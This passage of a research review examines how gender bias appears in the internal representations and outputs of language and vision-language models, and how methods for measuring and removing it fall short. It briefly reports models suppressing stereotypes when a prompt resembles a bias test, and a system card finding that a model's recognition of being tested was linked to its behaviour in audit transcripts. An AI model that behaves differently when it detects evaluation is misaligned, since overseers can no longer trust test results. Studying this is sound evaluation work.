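Their sample outputs suggest a reason. Before fine-tuning, an exercise about a librarian introduced Emily, who "works in a library". Afterwards, the text explained what librarians do in general, with no character and no pronoun. A bedtime story is hard to write that way, and Llama's story about a nurse featured a woman both before fine-tuning (Luna) and after it (Emma). If this explanation is right, fine-tuning mainly taught the model to avoid mentioning gender, which didn't help when the task required a character. Bouchouchi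 and colleagues did not test this directly, for example by requesting exercises with a named person.

Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) also used stories, and found that instruction tuning was associated with a closer match between embeddings and outputs. In *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, they compared the two for seven categories of stereotype about women. The correlation was 0.55 for LLaMA-2-7b-Chat, an instruction-tuned model that completed narratives, and 0.39 for BERT, which filled in missing words. The pattern for LLaMA-2 without instruction tuning was inconsistent.

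The two results are compatible. Instruction tuning can make a model better at following requests, so its stories express its associations more consistently, while training against bias makes other answers neutral. In Llama's bedtime stories, too, the correlation between latent scores and expressed bias stayed high after fine-tuning. It fell substantially in the language exercises, where the answers had become neutral but the vectors were still gendered.

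### Pictures of people whose gender is hidden

A vision-language model takes both text and an image, which it splits into patches, each with its own vector. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used an image generator to make 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations. An annotator discarded any picture with a visible sign of gender. Four open, instruction-tuned models then answered two questions about each picture.

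When the question was what the person was doing, three of the models gave gender-neutral descriptions in practically every case. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male. The second question was whether the person was male or female, "if you had to guess". The table gives the percentage of male guesses, next to the share of women in each occupation in the United States:

| Occupation | Women in the occupation (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
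|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

These guesses don't simply repeat stereotypes, since a model that did would call most hairdressers women. When asked to reason before guessing, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then guessed that the florist was male.

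To measure gender information inside the models, Marin-Llobet and colleagues mapped each image patch's vector into the space of the model's word embeddings. They found the patch's 20 nearest neighbours in a list of 21 female and 21 male words, counted each female word as 1 and each male word as −1, and averaged. A patch with 14 female neighbours and 6 male ones scores 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest gender lean. Pictures without people scored close to 0, and shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal.

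In the middle layers, the models' representations of pictures of florists, hairdressers, babysitters and preschool teachers leaned female, even though most of the models' guesses for them were male. The female lean weakened sharply towards the last layer, and in several cases turned slightly male. Male leans, such as the one for firefighters, lasted through the last layer. The mismatch is therefore mainly between the middle layers and the models' guesses, and a probe restricted to the last layer might have found little disagreement. Cleaners did not follow this pattern. Their pictures leaned male inside the models, and the models guessed male 98% of the time, although 86% of cleaners are women.

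A hypothetical example shows how a model can associate an occupation with women and still guess that the person is male. Suppose the model's log-odds of guessing "female" start at −3 for anyone whose gender is unclear, and the occupation adds 1 for a hairdresser and subtracts 1 for a firefighter. The log-odds are then −2 and −4, so the model guesses "female" 12% of the time for the hairdresser and 2% for the firefighter. It distinguishes the two occupations, but its male default is strong enough that it usually guesses "male" for both. The polarization score that Bouchouchi and colleagues use would be only about 0.05 for this pair, so a study of differences between occupations could miss the default almost entirely.

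A second method only modestly supports the internal measure. Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible, where it was up to 97% accurate. On the ambiguous pictures, its predictions correlated with the word-based score at 0.52. The two measures therefore share about 27% of their variation, so a picture can be female-leaning on one and not on the other. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest that the probe learned to rely on visible signs of gender that the ambiguous pictures lack.

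Ablation gives firmer evidence that the internal association affects the guesses. In Qwen2-VL, removing a gender direction from the image patches at one middle layer cut female guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%, and for preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. With only 20 pictures per occupation, those drops amount to seven and four pictures. Adding a female direction turned male guesses into female ones, while adding a random vector of matched size did not. The Llama ablation had no such control.

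The version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning had the same female lean in its middle layers and the same decline afterwards, but both were milder. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the asymmetry and later training amplifies it. The decline appears to be specific to images. When they gave the model only the names of occupations, the female association of words such as "nurse" grew stronger towards the last layer.

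The pictures may account for some of the results. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the internal male signal, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for a nurse. If the image generator tends to give its faceless figures male-looking clothes or builds, the guesses would partly reflect that. Real photographs gave similar results, but they covered only construction workers and medical staff, with ten pictures in each condition.

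### Scores that depend on the kind of test

A model's bias score varies with how the question is posed, and the gap between describing a picture and guessing a gender is one example. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias. Some tasks made their purpose obvious, such as choosing which of two people should lead a team, while others were less direct, such as completing a sentence about someone. The stereotype score is the share of prompts, excluding refusals, in which the model made the stereotyped choice. For gender, it averaged 0.654 across all models and tasks.

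One model in the study scored 0.16 when judging which of two statements was more plausible, which means it usually chose against the stereotype. It scored 0.87 when completing sentences, which means it usually followed the stereotype. Two developers who each ran a different one of these tests would reach opposite conclusions about the model.

Kumar and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI attribute the variation to models suppressing stereotypes when a prompt resembles a bias test. Their results only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision prompts, the most obvious test, but made the stereotyped choice in every one it answered. On sentence completion, it refused 1.6% and scored 0.574. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, it gave a stereotyped answer to roughly 77% of the decision prompts and 56% of the sentences. There is strong evidence that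 the score depends on the task, but not that less obvious tests consistently bring out more bias.

Kumar and colleagues measured only answers, so these scores are not direct evidence about representations. The neutral value is also not always 0.5. Some of the fill-in-the-blank prompts offer four groups, and random choices among them would match a stereotype about one group a quarter of the time.

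In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) point out that question-and-answer tests often count a refusal as a fair response, although the model may still encode an unfair preference. Their benchmark alters the model's internal activity during the test so that it refuses less often, then records its choices. They report that the preferences uncovered this way differ markedly from the models' direct answers. The method leaves the question unchanged and so avoids the bias that a cleverly worded prompt can introduce. But because the answers come from an altered model, they are better evidence of what the model encodes than of what users will see.

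### What developers publish

Developers report bias tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, divides its bias section into political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. BBQ is the part relevant to gender, and its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is "unknown". A model can learn to choose "unknown" on all of these ambiguous questions, however strongly its vectors associate a job or behaviour with one gender.

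Anthropic does examine its models' internals, but the card places that work in the alignment assessment, separate from the bias tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, includes a search of the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, the search linked such recognition to something the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour. The same uncertainty would apply to a bias test that a model recognises, although the audit wasn't specifically about gender.

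A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution to it about alignment tests in general, warning that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Outside researchers can question commercial models, as Kumar and colleagues did, but measuring latent polarization requires access to the vectors. Bouchouchi and colleagues and Marin-Llobet and colleagues both worked with open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are much smaller and older than the leading systems of late 2026. Only developers, or evaluators they give access to, can run the same comparison on closed models.

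## When remaining gender information counts as bias

A biography that contains "she" reveals its subject's gender to any reader. Keeping this information is not stereotyping, and a model can't resolve pronouns or translate correctly without it. The main objection to reading high compression as bias is therefore that, on ordinary biographies, a probe may mostly measure whether the encoder has preserved a pronoun.

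### How much of the signal comes from the words

Orgad and colleagues' baselines support the objection. Encoding a gender label takes 1 bit without model vectors, 0.18 bits with vectors from an untrained RoBERTa, and 0.10 bits with vectors from the pretrained model. The untrained network therefore achieves about 91% of the pretrained model's reduction. Fine-tuning on occupations lowered compression to 4.12, below the untrained network's 5.61. If compression measured bias, the fine-tuned encoder would be less biased than the untrained one, even though its occupation classifier has clear gender gaps.

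The remaining 9% doesn't measure learned stereotypes either, since pretraining can also make pronouns easier to detect in the representations. By design, the probing data has equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, so occupation alone doesn't help a probe predict gender. An encoder could associate "nurse" very strongly with women without any increase in compression. The association might even lower compression by moving the vectors of male nurses closer to those of women.

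The probe for the stereotypical gender of profession words, with the pronouns hidden, had a compression of only 0.96 on pretrained RoBERTa, no better than guessing. It could detect the stereotype only after the model was fine-tuned on coreference resolution. The two datasets differ in size, and a small number of professions gives a probe little to learn from, so this result doesn't prove that the pretrained model had no such stereotypes. But the same encoder had a compression of 10.12 on the biographies, which makes it hard to treat either number as the model's "gender bias".

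### Probing text without gendered words

A probe on scrubbed text has to rely mostly on indirect cues. Orgad and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell from 90.7% before scrubbing to 68.8% after, so the probe kept a little under half of its advantage over guessing.

Besides words tied to particular occupations, the cues included "children", "families" and "love" for women and "sports" for men. The strongest cue for women was "husband", which scrubbing is supposed to remove, so it apparently left some gendered words in the text.

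Other cues are facts about the person. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) includes a dietitian's biography from Bias in Bios that has no name or gendered pronoun but mentions pregnancy and "becoming a new mom". An encoder that represents this person as a woman correctly reflects the text. A probe on scrubbed biographies therefore tests something narrower than a probe on the originals, but it still doesn't isolate stereotypes. Measuring what pretraining contributes would also require probing an untrained network on the scrubbed text, because its vectors too retain information about words like "husband" and "sports".

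### GKnow

Veloso and Schütze built GKnow to compare factual gender and stereotype on matching prompts. Each prompt contains a cue for a gendered continuation. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the meaning of "sister" implies "she", while in "The nurse is nice, isn't", only a stereotype does. The cues include pronouns, names, factually gendered nouns, and stereotyped occupations and traits. Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the 91,490 examples to study Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

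They first looked for circuits, each being the smallest set of connections inside the model that reproduces at least 80% of its behaviour on one kind of prompt. To rank the connections, they estimated how much the output would change if each one carried the signal from a contrasting prompt instead. Then they tested each circuit on the other kinds of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for stating the gender of a stereotyped subject, such as a "nurturing person", also fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the cue was a pronoun. Some overlap is expected, because both tasks end in a choice between the same words, such as "male" and "female", and both circuits need the parts that make this choice.

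The second experiment was an ablation. Veloso and Schütze found the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and set their outputs to zero. The table gives Llama's average probabilities before and after they switched off 50 neurons:

| Continuation | Stereotyped prompts, before (%) | After (%) | Factual prompts, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.66 | 47.03 | 91.49 | 79.86 |
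| Opposite gender | 28.90 | 23.81 | 7.17 | 12.38 |
| Neutral word | 3.43 | 29.16 | 1.33 | 7.77 |

After the ablation, the probability of the expected gender fell by about 21 points on the stereotyped prompts and 12 points on the factual ones. On the stereotyped prompts, all of the lost probability went to neutral words such as "they", which is a reasonable way to refer to a nurse. But the expected gender was still 2.0 times as likely as the opposite one, down from 2.3 times before. On the factual prompts, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5, so by this comparison the ablation weakened the gender meaning of words like "sister" more than it weakened the stereotype about nurses.

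Benchmarks can miss this damage. StereoSet does not test factual gender, and its average probability for the stereotyped option did not change significantly, moving from 65.26% to 62.60%. On DiFair, which does test factual gender, turning off only ten neurons significantly reduced the gap between masculine and feminine words in sentences with a gender cue, from 45.57 to 40.31. The gap did not change significantly in sentences without a cue, where a smaller gap would have been an improvement.

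Veloso and Schütze conclude that bias and factual gender are severely entangled and that ablation is an unreliable way to debias a model. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. Ablation switches off a whole neuron, and a finer edit might still separate bias from factual gender even when the same neuron is involved in both.

### Stereotypes that outweigh the text

A model can also be biased because it makes too little use of factual gender. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, define bias as a tendency to fall back on learned associations when the context indicates a person's gender. They trained a BERT model from scratch on Dutch books, about 26 million words in all. Next they trained a linear classifier to separate the final-layer vectors of words such as "man" from those of words such as "woman". It was right more than 92% of the time. Its weights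 w define a gender direction, and the score of any other vector x is

score(x) = w · x

A positive score means male and a negative score female.

The 5,148 test sentences follow patterns such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). Klein and colleagues scored the vector of the profession word and checked whether the score's sign matched the subject's gender. The sign matched in 82.55% of the sentences that fit a stereotype and 43.71% of those that went against one.

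These averages combine two kinds of job title. Some Dutch titles have a female ending, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse, while unmarked titles can refer to anyone. The female ending had a strong effect, with 83% accuracy even for women in mostly male occupations. For women in the same occupations with unmarked titles, accuracy was 9%. Converting the accuracies for unmarked titles into the share of male readings shows how little the subject mattered:

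| Occupation | Read as male when the subject is a man (%) | Read as male when the subject is a woman (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 93 | 91 |
| Mostly female | 40 | 40 |

Replacing "the man" with "the woman" barely changed the result. The vectors may still have shifted without crossing zero, and the model may store the subject's gender in other directions. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they followed only one direction and did not test the model on a task. Their score also omits the constant that the classifier adds, so zero may not be the best dividing line.

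The size of the training set is another reason for caution. The English BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words, more than 100 times as many as this model, and may carry gender information from one word to another more reliably. But if a model behaves like this one, removing more gender information would not help, because the vector for "plumber" would need more information from "woman".

### First names and predicted occupations

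An and colleagues tested whether the gender associated with a first name affects a model's decisions. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, half about women and half about men, with names and gendered pronouns removed. Then they inserted each of 470 first names in turn and asked four open models for the person's occupation, using about 3.55 million prompts per model. Only the name changes between versions of a biography, so the name must cause any systematic difference in the answers.

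In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between how female a name is, according to US records, and how often the model recognised the person's occupation was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors. The model therefore recognised dietitians more often when they had female names and pastors more often when they had male ones. One biography describes a pastor who writes devotional books for sports fans. Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

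An and colleagues also measured each name's position along a gender direction inside the model, and correlated it with the probability of the correct occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between this internal measure and the bias in the answers was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. But the two differed greatly for some occupations. For nurses, Llama's answers had a bias of 0.66, while the internal measure was only 0.12. For accountants, the figures were −0.10 and −0.42. A developer who checked only the internal measure would have missed the bias about nurses and wrongly flagged accountants as a problem.

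The experiment is strong evidence that names affect the answers, but weaker evidence that gender does. Names also suggest ethnicity and age, and the 470 names came from four racial and ethnic groups. A correlation doesn't give the size of an effect. For dietitians, Llama's recognition rate ranged from roughly 55% to 70% depending on the name.

### From presence to use

A model can legitimately associate "Alejandra" with women, for example to choose a pronoun. In this experiment, the association is a problem because it affects a decision about occupation. A probe cannot detect this misuse because it shows only that the information is present.

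*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduces a test of whether a model uses a property. The test removes the property from the model's vectors, passes the edited vectors to the model's own prediction layer, and measures how the predictions change. If they stay the same, the model was probably not using the property. The paper tested linguistic properties such as parts of speech, and found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information to predict words. A fair comparison also measures the effect of removing the same number of random directions, since any edit to the vectors can change the predictions.

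The LEACE experiment on Bias in Bios is a test of this kind for gender. Erasing gender while leaving the occupation classifier unchanged more than halved the gap in true positive rates, so the classifier had been using something that the erasure removed. The ablation in Llama gave similar evidence for generated text. Such a test can show bias only if gender should be irrelevant to the task. When a model predicts a hidden "she" in a text about a woman, removing gender should make its predictions worse, and that decline is not a sign of bias.

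*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) casts doubt on the removal step. A probe learns whatever helps it predict the label, including features that are only correlated with gender. In an invented example, each vector has two coordinates. The first, g, encodes gender and averages 1 for women and −1 for men, with a variance of 0.5. The second, t, encodes the topic and averages 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, with a variance of 1, because more of the women write about health. If the variation is normal and independent, the best weight for each coordinate is twice its average for women divided by its variance:

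log-odds(female) = 4g + t

Using the topic as well as g raises the probe's accuracy from 92.1% to 93.3%, so the probe learns to use both. But removing the direction (4, 1) then deletes part of the topic information and leaves part of the gender information. A new classifier can still identify gender about 60% of the time. A second round of removal would delete the remaining gender information, but also the rest of the topic information.

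One could object that the topic in this example does help to predict gender. The 2022 paper therefore constructs a setup that makes it as easy as possible for the probe to learn only the concept's own features, but the probe still gives some weight to other features.

This matters both for removing gender information and for testing whether a layer uses it. If an occupation layer relies only on topic, the removal changes its predictions, so the layer appears to have used gender. If the removal leaves some gender information behind, the predictions of a layer that does use gender may change less than they should. The drop in the LEACE experiment does not show whether the classifier relied on pronouns or on topics that differ between women and men, because LEACE removes every average difference between the two groups' vectors.

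Changing the text avoids this problem because the researcher doesn't have to estimate which part of a vector represents gender. According to the 2022 paper, methods such as data augmentation can work where researchers can make the change in the input. An and colleagues did this with names. The approach is harder to apply to indirect cues such as an interest in sports, because replacing the interest changes what the biography is about.

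### Whether a fair system needs to represent gender

One position is that gender information that can be extracted from a model's representations is a risk even if the model doesn't currently use it, because someone who later trains a new classification layer on them can bring the bias back, as in the retraining test by Orgad and colleagues.

This argument applies best to accidental misuse. An employer who wants to discriminate can read "she" in the application, so erasing gender from the vectors hinders only an employer who doesn't have the text. But a layer trained on past hiring decisions can learn to use gender without anyone intending it, and vectors that hide gender would make this harder. Orgad and colleagues themselves accept that a bias found in the representations is only theoretically harmful until there is evidence from a concrete task.

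The opposing view is that a system may need to represent gender to treat people fairly. Sun and colleagues attribute a version of it to Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the 2017 paper that introduced WEAT. In their summary, debiasing word embeddings blinds a system's perception instead of teaching it to act fairly. The 2017 paper is less direct, and recommends stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable, for example through mathematical rules against discrimination in decisions.

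An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), is closer to the summary. It argues that prejudice cannot be entirely eliminated from a system that learns from human culture, and that the system has to compensate for it instead. It points out that people can also use explicit knowledge to behave fairly despite their learned biases.

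They argue in part that facts and stereotypes come from the same statistics. Caliskan and colleagues measured how much closer the vectors of 50 occupation words were to female words than to male words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. This association is useful for answering questions about the labour market, but using it to judge one applicant is prejudice. Editing the vectors removes the association for both uses.

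Some systems, such as those for translation, need more gender information. "I am happy" becomes "je suis heureux" in French if the speaker is a man and "je suis heureuse" if she is a woman. Sun and colleagues report that translation systems tend to assume a male speaker, and that adding a tag with the speaker's gender significantly improved translations for women. They also report that when an early method removed the gender component from every word in a set of embeddings, "he" moved from 1,826th to 6th among the words closest to "she". Researchers may need the biased associations too. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022), which proposes a debiasing method, warns that removing gender could make a model much less useful for gender studies.

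A classifier may also have to use gender information to recognise men and women at equal rates. Suppose a system scores how well biographies fit nursing, and male nurses write less typical biographies, so their scores average 1 while female nurses' scores average 2. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a cutoff of 1 recognises 84% of the female nurses and 50% of the male ones. Lowering the cutoff for men to 0 would make the rates equal, but the system can only do this if it has information about gender. The lower cutoff would also admit more men who are not nurses, and could treat a man and a woman with the same score differently, which is itself open to objection.

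These examples justify keeping gender information that a person has stated. They give much less support for keeping a guess based on someone's interests or writing style, because the guess may be wrong and the person may not have wanted to reveal their gender. The examples also depend on someone adding rules for fair behaviour, which the new layers in the retraining test did not have.
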